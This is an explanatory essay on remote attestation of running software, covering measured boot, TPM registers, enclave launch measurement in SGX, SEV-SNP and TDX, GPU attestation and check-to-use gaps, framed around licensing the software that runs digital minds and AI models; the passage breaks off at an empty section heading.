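# Load-time measurement and runtime attestation: what each can certify about software after it starts

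## What a remote check of running software is meant to show

Remote attestation lets one party, the verifier, obtain evidence about the software on a distant computer, the prover. *Remote Attestation*, a review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), defines it as a security service through which a trusted verifier can reason about the internal state of an untrusted prover that malware may already have infected. The review's examples are small networked devices such as hospital equipment and household sensors, but the same methods are now used on cloud servers and machines that run AI models. Some methods identify software before it starts (load-time measurement), and others gather evidence while it runs (runtime attestation).

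A machine's own operating system can't be relied on to report what the machine is running, so the evidence has to come from somewhere below the software being checked. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck) points out that an attacker who controls the operating system can force the monitoring software to report a healthy state. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) finds the same weakness in the logs that AI agents keep of their own actions. If an operator quietly swaps the audited model for another, the log can still be complete and correctly signed, because the signature proves only that someone held the signing key.

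### One exchange between prover and verifier

Suppose a licensing authority wants to check a company's server. When the server starts, before the authority sends anything, a small protected component computes a cryptographic hash of the software the server is about to run. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file or a stretch of memory. Changing one bit of the input gives a very different hash, and for the hash functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash. The component records the hash where that software cannot alter it, often in the registers of a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This recorded hash is called a measurement.

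Banks and colleagues describe the exchange in four steps. The verifier generates a challenge, sends it to the prover, receives a proof of the prover's state, and checks it. The challenge is a nonce, a random number that the verifier has never used before. On a server with a TPM, the proof is a quote, which is a report that contains the measurements and the nonce and is signed with a key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read.

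*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the verifier in a system for auditing AI-assisted funding decisions. The signature must trace back to the hardware manufacturer's certificate. The measurement must match the reference value, which is the hash expected from approved software. The nonce must be the one the verifier has just sent, since otherwise a machine could answer with an old quote saved when it was running approved software.

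Sokolov ran a small trial of these checks on a single workstation with a software imitation of a TPM, using a digest in one of the registers to stand in for the AI model. With the expected digest and a fresh nonce, the check passed. When Sokolov put a different digest in the register, as if someone had swapped the model, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference values. When Sokolov replayed the first quote in answer to a new nonce, the freshness check failed. The trial demonstrates the protocol but nothing about real hardware, and it did not hash an actual model. Sokolov notes that measuring the model file is an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. If a deployment skips that step, a quote can match every reference value without showing which model the machine loaded.

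The component that computes the first hash and the key that signs the quote produce no evidence about themselves, so the verifier has to trust someone, usually the manufacturer, to vouch for them. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, calls such a part a root of trust. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), a survey of runtime defences, distinguishes three jobs a root of trust can do: measuring the system, storing the secret keys, and signing the reports. A fault in any of these undermines every quote the machine produces, and a verifier who looks only at quotes may never notice it.

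The nonce proves that the machine signed the quote after the verifier sent the challenge, but not that the measurements inside are equally recent. A quote signed today can contain a hash computed when the server last restarted, months earlier. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine may have generated the values long before signing them, for instance at boot, and that its state may change immediately after it produces the evidence.

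On many newer machines, the check covers only an enclave, which is a region of memory or a whole virtual machine that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer and can produce quotes for. The hardware feature that provides enclaves is called a trusted execution environment. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, describes such an environment as providing a level of assurance about the confidentiality of data and the integrity of both data and code. The verifier no longer has to trust much of the software outside the enclave, but still has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

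### Why anyone would want such checks on digital minds

The case for extending these checks to minds stored as data comes from Bostrom and Shulman (2023). In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, they tentatively argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Their main reason is that someone could create a digital mind, imprison it, mistreat it, copy it against its will or kill it inside a single computer, with nothing visible from outside. They suggest that such minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse.

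Other reasons concern everyone else. A digital mind may be someone's livelihood or a large part of a state's wealth, and a single act of piracy could take it. For the mind itself, piracy could amount to kidnapping. Anyone able to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause could overwhelm a one-person, one-vote system. Copying would also strain a universal basic income, because it can add recipients far faster than human births do. A firm or state that creates minds for profit may lack the sympathies that normally restrain parents.

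This depends partly on whether software can be conscious, which Bostrom and Shulman accept and others deny. The worries about votes and public money require only that the law comes to treat some programs as persons. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one. If so, a regulator would need to know what is running, because an inventory of stored files would miss much of what matters.

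Monitoring private computers is an alarming idea, and attestation appeals partly because the verifier need not see inside the machine. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that forgets what it saw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the nearest present equivalent, in which an AI developer uses enclaves to prove properties of a workload to a regulator without handing over the model's architecture, training data or weights. It rates the method as still needing research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. Attestation also doesn't protect privacy automatically. In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) describe how a coercive verifier could use the same protocols to extract serial numbers, software inventories and other details that the owner would rather keep private.

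Companies already sell some of the parts needed to check running software remotely. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model, runtime and system prompt it approves. Google and Amazon both rent out enclaves, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, found that neither offered attested execution through the interfaces most customers use to reach their hosted models.

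### One licence, four claims

Suppose a company is licensed to run one approved emulator on one approved mind file. The mind file stores the state of a digital mind, and the emulator reads and runs it. The emulator is therefore an interpreter, a program whose behaviour depends on what it reads. Nobody has built an emulator for a full digital mind. The closest existing arrangement is an AI model, where a general-purpose program loads a large file of weights and nearly everything distinctive about the result comes from that file. The licensing authority holds the reference values for both the emulator and the mind file, and may send the company's server a nonce at any time.

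What the authority wants to hear is that the server is running the approved software. That statement contains four claims:

1. The right code was loaded.
2. The code has not changed since.
3. The code executed as written.
4. The code worked on the approved data.

Measurement at launch supports the claim about loading rather well. According to Bicakci, passing the three checks is evidence that a machine started in the approved state inside a genuine enclave. Elsewhere, the same paper describes attestation more broadly, as certifying that the correct model processed the unmodified input. The three checks alone do not establish this. The approved program must also hash its actual inputs and outputs, and nothing can have interfered with the program by the time it does.

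Common practice mostly assumes that code stays the same after it starts. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft led by the American research organisation MITRE, calls current cloud attestation "overwhelmingly static". Such attestation checks a workload at boot and takes that state to persist. An emulator that passed the check may later load unauthorised code, or an intruder may plant a rootkit (malicious code in the core of the operating system), and the launch measurement will not change.

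The claim that code executed as written can be false even when every byte of the code is correct. Ammar and colleagues distinguish three things in a program's memory that an attacker might corrupt: the code; control data, such as the return addresses that tell the processor where to continue when a function ends; and all other data. An attacker who corrupts control data can make the processor run fragments of the approved emulator in an order that no programmer intended. If the authority hashed the emulator's code again at that moment, it would still get the reference value. Control-flow attestation is meant to detect such attacks by recording the branches, calls and returns that a program took.

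The remaining thing to check is the data, because an unaltered emulator can run correctly on the wrong mind file without anything about the code or its execution looking irregular. Bicakci lists milder threats of this kind in the funding office, where a misconfigured or dishonest system might use a substitute model or give the right model a trimmed copy of the application. An attacker can also alter the data after the program has read it into memory. In this case, which Ammar and colleagues call a data-only attack, the program takes only paths that exist in its design, but a corrupted value determines which one.

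MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), written to accompany the framework by Spina and colleagues, excludes data-only attacks, such as changing a flag to mark a user as an administrator. It treats them as application faults to be fixed with better software. This exclusion is reasonable for a web service, where it leaves out one class of bug, but awkward for the licensed emulator. The emulated mind is data, so the exclusion would leave out most of what the licence is about.

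All four claims also assume that the machine answering the challenge is what it appears to be. Spina and colleagues treat this as a separate layer, checking whether the workload runs inside a genuine enclave with known-good firmware before they examine the software.

### The outside intruder and the operator

How hard it is to establish the four claims depends on who might want to falsify them. Most of the attestation literature assumes an outside intruder. Banks and colleagues distinguish five kinds of adversary by how close they get to the machine, and say the most common is the most distant, who infects devices remotely with malware. Three of the five need physical proximity or possession, and most protocols disregard them because a protocol can do little against someone who can work on the chip directly. Under this assumption, the owner and the verifier want the same thing. Ounsworth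 and Tschofenig observe that the standard architecture assumes this too, because it treats the purpose of attestation as letting the prover demonstrate its own trustworthiness.

A licensing scheme cannot depend on the operator being honest. The company in the example owns the server, holds the administrator's passwords and can open the case. It can run an unlicensed mind without breaking into anything, by starting the genuine emulator, letting the authority collect a valid quote, and supplying a different mind file. The claims about loading, change and execution would all still be true. A scheme that measures only the emulator may therefore work well against an intruder but give the authority almost no protection against the licensee.

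Designers of attestation sometimes treat the owner as a suspect. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's owner must be unable to extract or modify its attestation keys, because an owner who had the keys could forge evidence. Enclave designs extend this suspicion to the host machine and those who run it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* adds a potentially misbehaving host to the usual attackers. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts the infrastructure's owner among the parties an enclave may need to keep out, and MITRE lists the system operator separately from the external attacker.

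These designs, though, mainly protect a cloud customer, who chooses the workload, from a cloud provider that might interfere with it. In the licensing example, one company is both customer and provider. The enclave can stop the company from reading or rewriting the emulator's memory, but the company still decides which software to start and what input to give it. The closest match on MITRE's list is the malicious insider at the customer, who has valid credentials to deploy software and uses them to break the organisation's rules.

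Physical access makes the mismatch worse. MITRE leaves probing and glitching of chips out of scope because, in its view, the cloud provider's own security controls deal with them. If the operator is the adversary, it runs those controls, so the authority would have to rely much more on the hardware's tamper resistance or keep the machines on premises that the company does not control.

The company could also stop answering. MITRE concedes that no enclave can prevent an operator from shutting down a machine or dropping its network traffic, and has the verifier treat prolonged silence as a failure. A licence could apply the same rule to registered servers. But a second server that the company never registered receives no nonces and sends no quotes, and attestation on the first server will not reveal it. Bostrom and Shulman want governance to reach any hardware capable of housing a mind, which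 also requires knowing where that hardware is.

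## Measuring software at boot or launch

Before the licensed company's server can start the emulator, it has to run the machine's built-in firmware, a boot loader that finds the operating system on disk, and the kernel at the core of that operating system. Any of these programs could interfere with the emulator or with whatever program hashes it. Measured boot deals with this by having each stage hash the next before starting it.

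### Building the record

The chain starts with a small piece of code that nothing else checks. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe how this root of trust usually hashes its own code first, after which each running component hashes the one that will run next. The components send their hashes to the TPM, which has 24 registers for measurements. Software can't write to these registers directly. It can only ask the TPM to extend one:

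new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The hash always has the same length, so one register can cover any number of components.

Suppose the firmware F, the boot loader B and the kernel K all go into one register, which starts at zero when the machine powers on:

- R1 = H(0 ‖ H(F))
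- R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(B))
- R3 = H(R2 ‖ H(K))

A verifier with copies of the approved F, B and K can calculate R3 in advance and compare it with the value in the quote.

A simplified rule, with arithmetic in place of hashing, shows why the order matters. Each update triples the register's old value, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits. If the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel are 12, 45 and 7, the register goes from 0 to 12, then to 81 (36 + 45), then to 50 (243 + 7 = 250). If the kernel's measurement arrives before the boot loader's, the register goes to 12, then 43, and ends at 74 instead of 50. According to *BootKeeper* (2019), with a real hash function the only way to get a given value is to repeat the same measurements in the same order.

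Now suppose someone has altered the boot loader, so that its measurement is 46. The firmware records this before the altered loader runs, and the register stands at 82. The loader now controls the machine and can send the TPM any number, but the TPM will only extend the register with it. Under the toy rule, the loader could hide the change by sending 4 instead of 7, which brings the register back to 50. With a real hash function, it would have to find a number m for which H(R2′ ‖ m) equals the approved R3, where R2′ is the value that already includes the loader's own hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

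The altered loader can still start an unapproved kernel and send the TPM the hash of the approved one. The verifier therefore cannot trust entries made after an unapproved component starts, and has to check the entries in order from the root of trust. The root measured the firmware. If the firmware is an approved version, it measured the boot loader correctly. If the boot loader is approved too, the verifier can trust its measurement of the next component, and so on. This reasoning fails at the first unapproved entry, but that entry stays in the record.

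A measurement stays in the TPM's register only until the register resets to zero, which should happen only when the whole machine restarts. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that reset certain types of TPM while the machine kept running, after which the register no longer reflected what the machine had run. Some of these attacks need physical access to the chip, which the operator has.

A register value doesn't show which components went into it, so the computer also keeps an event log that lists each measurement. The verifier checks that every entry matches a known component, repeats the extend operations, and compares the result with the signed register. The log needs no special protection because a forged entry would make the result differ from the register. An unmeasured component is harder to catch because it is missing from both the log and the register, so the two still match.

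### Secure boot and measured launch

Secure boot, or verified boot, also works through the stages in order, but it checks signatures against keys embedded in the machine and usually halts if a check fails. Measured boot records an unapproved component and lets it run. Many machines do both. The record is more useful to the licensing authority, because refusing to start bad software produces no evidence for anyone elsewhere. A signature check also accepts anything the key's owner has signed, including old versions with known faults, while a measurement identifies one exact version.

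The record can also affect the machine itself. *BootKeeper* describes sealing, in which the TPM encrypts data, such as the disk encryption key, and decrypts it only when the registers hold particular values. If the disk key is sealed this way, a machine that starts with an altered boot loader can't unlock its disk.

A chain that begins at power-on includes a lot of firmware, and the verifier needs reference values for all of it. A measured launch starts a separate chain later, when the machine is already running. Intel's version is Trusted Execution Technology (TXT). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes it as a hardware-enforced launch that measures the critical launch components, including the initial state of the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), into additional TPM registers. Those registers reset at each such launch, so the new chain doesn't depend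 on every program that ran beforehand. It still depends on some firmware, because one privileged firmware mode stays active after the launch, and researchers have broken into that mode several times.

### Measuring an enclave

The company's own software loads the code into an enclave, but the processor hashes it. A dishonest host can load the wrong code, but it can't stop the measurement from changing.

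The main designs differ in how much they enclose. *Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts enclaves that hold part of one program, such as those of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), with designs that enclose a whole virtual machine, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). With an SGX enclave, the verifier must trust the application and a small support library. With a protected virtual machine, it must also trust a complete operating system, but existing software runs there with little change.

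SGX builds its measurement as the host loads the enclave. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, go through the steps:

1. One instruction creates the enclave and starts a SHA-256 hash with its size and other settings.
2. Another adds a 4,096-byte page of memory. This puts the page's position and permissions into the hash, but not its contents.
3. A third hashes the contents, 256 bytes at a time, so a full page takes 16 calls.
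4. A final instruction closes the hash, and only then can the enclave's code run.

Adding a page to an enclave and hashing its contents are separate steps, so a designer can leave a page's contents out of the measurement. The measurement is still valid, and it is the same whatever the host puts in that page. The authority therefore has to know what a reference value covers as well as the value itself.

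SGX also reports a hash of the public key that identifies the enclave's developer, so a verifier can accept anything from a trusted developer without knowing the exact code. Chen and Zhang reject this approach when the user and the developer are different parties, as they are under the licence. If the company develops its own emulator, a check on the developer's key would let the company approve its own changes.

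SEV-SNP applies the extend idea to a virtual machine's starting memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that an on-chip security processor measures the memory one page at a time. For each page, it hashes the current digest together with the page's address, type, access permissions and a hash of its contents to get the next digest. Loading the same pages in another order, or at other addresses, gives a different final digest.

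In a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options, the initial ramdisk (a small file system that the kernel uses while starting) and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover disks that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. For a few of the memory pages present at launch, the digest includes the addresses but not the contents, because the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) will fill the pages itself or because they hold keys that differ at every launch.

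TDX stores measurements in one fixed register and four extendable ones. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the fixed register covers the first pages of memory, measured in 256-byte blocks, and nothing can extend it once the hypervisor finalises it. Those pages hold only the virtual firmware, so a verifier who checks only the fixed register has checked just the firmware. When the firmware runs, it measures its configuration into one extendable register and the kernel, start-up options and initial ramdisk into another, using the same formula as a TPM. The guest requests every later extension, so those entries depend on the same forward reasoning as measured boot.

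| Technology | What it isolates | What the launch measurement covers | Registers that software can extend later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Part of one program | Layout of the enclave and the contents its designer chose to hash | None |
| SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Firmware and, in a typical launch, kernel, options and initial ramdisk | None |
| TDX | A virtual machine | Virtual firmware | Four |

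Rezabek and colleagues write that their method needs runtime measurements, so the missing registers in SEV-SNP limit it. Their absence also matters when the guest loads more code.

### What a GPU adds

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and an emulator for a digital mind might too. A quote from the main processor wouldn't show whether the GPU was genuine or whether its firmware had been altered. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore produce their own attestation reports.

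*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs NVIDIA's GPU attestation process, parts of which the company has not published. Each GPU carries a unique key from the factory, and a chain of certificates connects that key to NVIDIA. The GPU's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to fetch signed lists of acceptable hashes from NVIDIA, then checks the records against the lists. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) add in *ENCLAVEX* that the GPU includes the verifier's nonce in what it signs.

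The program that makes these checks usually runs inside the protected virtual machine. A remote authority that accepts its result relies on the main processor's quote, which shows whether that program is the approved one. In Schambach and colleagues' system, a separate service receives both reports and releases decryption keys to the application only when the virtual machine, the GPU and the application have all passed.

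The GPU's report gives evidence about the device and its firmware, but it doesn't identify the model the GPU is running, because the weights are loaded later as data. Lost performance is not much of an obstacle to using such GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that running language models in protected mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system, though the loss reached 30 to 40 per cent with ordinary settings. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

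### What a valid quote proves

Asad and colleagues end their account of SEV-SNP with two lists, which apply with small changes to the other designs. A valid report proves that:

- genuine AMD hardware running SEV-SNP produced it;
- the hardware has particular versions of its firmware and microcode;
- the guest started from a particular set of measured bytes;
- the guest supplied particular data, such as a nonce, when it asked for the report;
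- a particular party authorised the launch, if the guest's owner used an optional signed statement called an Identity Block.

It does not prove that:

- the guest's code is correct or secure;
- the guest has stayed uncompromised since launch;
- the hypervisor is behaving properly outside the protected boundary;
- no information is leaking through side channels, such as the timing of operations;
- the code does what its vendor claims.

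Even the item about genuine hardware has an exception. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. With it, they could forge reports for those processors at any firmware version, so requiring recent firmware wouldn't help the authority. The authority would have to refuse the affected processors altogether.

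A launch quote therefore supports only the first of the four claims behind the licence, that the right code was loaded. It can also provide evidence about the data, but only if the data was among the measured bytes or the guest included a hash of it in the report.

Support for the first claim also depends on how the company packages its software. The SEV-SNP digest covers the emulator if it is in the initial ramdisk. If the emulator is on a disk that the guest mounts after starting, the digest will be the same whichever emulator is there. The authority would then be certifying an operating system, and would need that system to check the emulator. The mind file, which could be very large, raises the same problem.

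A quote doesn't show where the machine is, either. Location matters because enclave makers leave physical attacks out of their guarantees, and Rezabek and colleagues note that recent ones used equipment costing under 1,000 dollars. They propose combining the enclave's quote with one from a TPM whose certificate comes from a cloud provider, so that the verifier can tell that both come from the same machine in that provider's data centre. They tested this on Google's servers with TDX and TXT. The scheme assumes that a cloud provider wouldn't risk its reputation by attacking its own hardware, so it doesn't help the authority if the licensed company owns the data centre.

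### What the verifier needs

A quote is useful only if the authority knows which hash to expect. The most independent way to find out is to build the software from source and compute the measurement. Asad and colleagues explain that this works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who builds the same source gets the same bytes. A timestamp in a file or a slightly different library version is enough to change the result. Without reproducible builds, the authority has to accept a hash from whoever compiled the program. If that is the licensed company, a match shows only that the company ran the program whose hash it submitted.

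Outsiders cannot reproduce the measurement of closed software. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of the layer that Microsoft's Azure cloud placed between the hypervisor and the customer's virtual machine. Until Microsoft released an open version, customers could not rebuild that layer and compare its hash with the one in their attestation reports.

Someone must then keep the list of reference values up to date. Lacko and Švenda tested how hard this is in practice by recording all the traffic between virtual machines and a software TPM. They covered releases from 2020 to 2025 of systemd, which manages start-up on most major versions of Linux, and started each NixOS test system 1,000 times. The registers mostly behaved as the documentation described, but there were several surprises:

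- Early releases made a measurement that the documentation didn't mention. Developers had added it in 2016, and it stayed undocumented until 2021.
- A 2022 release moved one measurement from register 8 to register 12.
- On newer systems, some measurements were missing from the main event log and appeared only in separate files.

None of these involved an attack. An authority with last year's reference values, or only the main log, could have rejected an uncompromised machine. Frequent false alarms would be a serious problem for a licensing scheme, because officials who get used to explaining away mismatches may explain away one caused by an attack.

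The number of reference values the authority needs depends on the design. Suppose it approves three versions of the firmware, four boot loaders and five kernels. If their measurements all go into one register, there are 60 acceptable final values. With an event log, the authority needs only 12 hashes, because it can check each entry separately and then replay the log. SEV-SNP's launch digest has no such log, so each approved combination needs its own reference value, which also depends on the number of virtual processors.

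With an Identity Block, the verifier can check who signed the guest's expected digest instead of keeping a list of every image. The guest's owner signs the digest before launch, and the security processor won't start a guest that doesn't match it, much as in secure boot. To enforce the licence, the authority would have to hold the signing key itself and require that key's hash in each report, because the host can omit the Identity Block and the company could otherwise sign its own.

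The authority must also remove values from the list, because a faulty version of the emulator that it approved last year will produce a valid quote as long as its hash remains there. The processor's firmware presents the same problem, and Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to set a minimum version and check whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificates.

Finally, the authority has to know where in the quote to look for its nonce. A TPM puts the nonce in the structure it signs. In SEV-SNP, the guest puts it in a 64-byte field that can hold any data the guest chooses, and the security processor signs the report with that field included. The same field can stop the company from answering the authority on one machine while forwarding the nonce to another that is running approved software. The guest creates a new key pair for encrypting the connection and puts a hash of the public key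 in the field with the nonce, so the authority can check that its connection ends inside the guest that produced the report. This works only if nobody has broken into the guest before it requests the report, since an intruder could make it supply a different key.

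## Keeping the measurement true after launch

The emulator may run for months after the authority receives its first valid quote, and the licence depends on the emulator's code staying the same throughout. The interval between measuring something and using it is the check-to-use gap, which security researchers usually call TOCTOU (time of check to time of use).

Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues (2008), in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, demonstrated the gap on an ordinary PC. They wrote a small login program, let the machine load and measure it, and then altered one instruction of its password check in memory. The program accepted wrong passwords, but the TPM's registers still held the approved measurement. Once they reversed the change, a later measurement of the program's memory would also have looked normal. The demonstration required a kernel flaw, which they considered realistic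 given the record of commodity operating systems.

The gap also affects sealed keys. If someone alters a certification authority's software after launch, the registers still hold the approved values, so the TPM releases the signing key to the altered software.

### How a measurement goes out of date

The login program is an example of the simplest case, in which memory changes after it is hashed. An enclave stops the host machine from writing directly to the emulator's memory, so a change would have to come from inside, either from a fault in the emulator or from other software running in the same protected virtual machine.

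Storage can also stop matching its hash. Suppose the emulator's virtual machine hashes a file on disk when it starts and reads parts of it again hours later. The disk is outside the enclave and belongs to the company, so the later read may return different bytes. The hash gives assurance only about the file as first read.

The hardest change to detect is one that someone makes and undoes between two checks. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of sensors that meter a city's electricity. If the verifier checks them once per billing cycle, someone could install software that reports false readings and restore the approved software just before the check. More careful hashing would not help, because the memory is back in its approved state by then. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained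 IoT Devices* (2024) states the general limit that an authentic result reflects the prover's code only at the time the prover computes it.

### Preventing the change

One widely used rule forbids any page of memory from being writable and executable at the same time. The processor enforces the rule with permission bits that the kernel sets for each page. An intruder who writes to a page then can't run what is on it, and can't overwrite executable pages.

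The rule works only if the kernel applies it everywhere. In *Analyzing and Improving Linux Kernel Memory Protection*, Liakh built an abstract model of the Linux kernel's memory protection and used it to find several serious violations of the rule in the kernel itself. Liakh wrote five patches, and the kernel's developers accepted four. Even if the kernel applies the rule everywhere, an intruder who takes control of the kernel can change the permission bits.

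On small devices, hardware can enforce the rule instead. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes a design called CASU, which blocks all writes to program memory except authenticated updates and refuses to execute anything from data memory. Malware therefore can't alter the program between checks. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon object that making program memory unchangeable while a device runs rules out remote updates, and that someone holding the device can still reprogram it directly. CASU's authenticated updates answer the first objection, but the second matters more for the licence because the operator holds the machine.

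For storage, the equivalent protection is to verify each block every time the machine reads it. Linux has a feature for this called dm-verity, which uses a tree of hashes. Take a disk of 2⁴⁰ bytes, about a terabyte, divided into 4,096-byte blocks:

- The disk has 2²⁸ blocks. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block.
- The hashes of all the disk's blocks fill 2²¹ further blocks.
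- The hashes of those blocks fill 2¹⁴ blocks, the next level fills 128, and the last level fills one.
- The hash of that last block is the root hash, a single 32-byte value that depends on every bit of the disk.

To read a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. It then checks the block containing that stored hash in the same way, and continues up to the root of the hash tree. This takes at most five hash computations, and the tree adds less than 1 per cent to the storage.

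A typical SEV-SNP launch digest covers the kernel's start-up options. If those include the root hash, the digest also indirectly covers an emulator on a disk that the virtual machine mounts later. If the root hash is measured and the approved kernel enforces the check, reading an altered block causes an error, no matter how long after launch the block was changed. The method suits only storage that is never supposed to change, and it doesn't protect a block once it is in memory.

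### Trapping writes to measured memory

Bratus and colleagues wanted the TPM to reflect changes to measured memory. They proposed modifying the memory management unit, the part of the processor that translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations and checks permissions on every access. Certain events would then cause a trap, which interrupts the processor and starts a handler that updates the TPM.

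The design has to trap writes to the program's own addresses and also watch the underlying physical memory and the tables that translate addresses. Another process might have write access to the same physical memory. A change to the tables might point the program at different memory or make its read-only pages writable.

They considered two ways for the handler to respond to a trap. It could hash the memory again after every change and extend a TPM register with the result, so that the register always reflected the current contents. Or it could extend the register with a random number at the first change and then stop watching. They chose the random number because it adds less overhead. Nobody can reverse an extension, so the register stays wrong even if the intruder restores the original code. The verifier can therefore detect a change that was later undone, but it can't tell what changed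 or when.

Modifying a real processor would have taken a lot of work, so they imitated one in software using Xen, a hypervisor that already handled every update to its guests' translation tables. The guest's kernel reported to Xen which physical pages and table entries the program's code used. When Xen detected a forbidden change, it alerted a privileged virtual machine, which extended the guest's virtual TPM with a random number. On a 2 GHz Pentium, the prototype detected all three attacks they tried: writing through another process, redirecting the program to other memory, and removing its read-only protection.

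There is little evidence on the overhead. Bratus and colleagues call it "almost negligible" without printing figures, and *Exploring the Integration of Memory Management and Trusted Computing* (D'Cunha, 2007) reports minimal overhead for the same prototype. The design does make programs slower to start, because the kernel has to load all of a program's code at the start instead of fetching pages as the program needs them.

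The prototype did not cover devices that write to memory without going through the memory management unit, which Bratus and colleagues listed as an open problem when they presented the work. The prototype also relied on the hypervisor. This is reasonable against an outside intruder in the guest, but the licensed company controls its own hypervisor and could switch the monitoring off. The hardware version would avoid this weakness if a processor manufacturer built it.

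### Measuring again

If nothing prevents or traps changes to memory, the machine can rehash it periodically. A protected component has to compute the new hash, because requesting a fresh quote doesn't do this by itself.

Suppose such a component checks the emulator's code every T minutes, and an intruder alters the code and restores it d minutes later. If the intruder can't tell when the next check is due, the alteration is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so the chance that a check falls within those d minutes is d/T. With hourly checks and code that stays altered for six minutes, that is 6/60, or 10 per cent.

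The chance that n such visits all escape detection is 0.9ⁿ, which is 48 per cent for seven visits. The intruder must make about 22 visits before the authority has a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the intruder needs only one visit, for example to copy a secret, the authority has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The visit is no longer than the interval between checks. A longer one is certain to be caught.
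- Each check is instantaneous, covers the altered memory and never misses a change.
- The intruder can't block or falsify a check.
- The intruder can't predict a check or notice one coming.
- Nothing learned on one visit helps in timing the next.

Checks at exact hourly intervals soon violate the assumption that an intruder cannot predict them, because an intruder who observes one knows that the next is an hour away. Random intervals are better. If they average T, and the time since the last check does not help predict the next, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−d/T). For the same figures this is 9.5 per cent, so random timing lowers the chance of detection only slightly. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, also suggest that irregular intervals may give the prover an advantage over malware that comes and goes.

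An unpredictable schedule at the verifier's end isn't enough, however. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that malware on the prover may be watching the channel that carries the verifier's request. The malware could then erase itself when the request arrives, so the check has to start on the prover itself, without warning.

In ERASMUS, protected code on the device measures the memory on a schedule after launch, and the verifier collects the results later. Each record contains the time, a hash of the memory and a message authentication code, which is a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The records can be stored in ordinary memory because malware can't forge them, and the verifier treats missing or damaged records as a sign of infection. The clock also needs protection, because malware that can set the time can make the timestamps wrong.

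A device can measure itself on one schedule while the verifier collects the records on another. With hourly measurements and daily collection, the verifier would receive 24 records a day. An intrusion lasting over an hour would leave a trace, but the verifier might not see it for most of a day. Collecting records more often would shorten that delay, but detecting briefer intrusions would require more frequent measurements.

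Hashing a large memory also takes time, and malware could use that time to move from a part that hasn't been hashed to one that has. Many designs therefore stop all other software during the measurement, which is a problem for a machine with time-critical work. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) describes an alternative that divides memory into blocks, hashes them in a secret random order, and lets other software run between blocks. With n blocks, malware that fits in one block and doesn't know the order escapes detection at each step with probability 1 − 1/n, and has about a 37 per cent chance of escaping all n steps. Seven complete passes reduce that chance to below one in a thousand. In the paper's tests, small blocks left other tasks almost undisturbed but needed much more protected memory to store the order.

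Intervals vary widely. *ESAU* (2026) chooses 30 minutes to an hour for its large networks of small devices, and reports that Keylime, a TPM-based attestation system, starts a new attestation every 2 seconds by default. If the emulator's memory were hashed every 2 seconds, a six-minute visit could not escape detection. A visit of a fifth of a second, which is a long time for a computer, would still have a 90 per cent chance of escaping it.

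Closing the gap completely this way can take most of the processor's time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon give the example of a small 8 MHz processor that needs 3.6 million cycles, about half a second, to measure 4 kilobytes. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million cycles to arrive, do its work and leave. To be sure of catching it, the device must take a measurement before ordinary software has run for a million cycles. Ordinary software then gets at most 1 million of every 4.6 million cycles, or about 22 per cent.

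### Recording the last change

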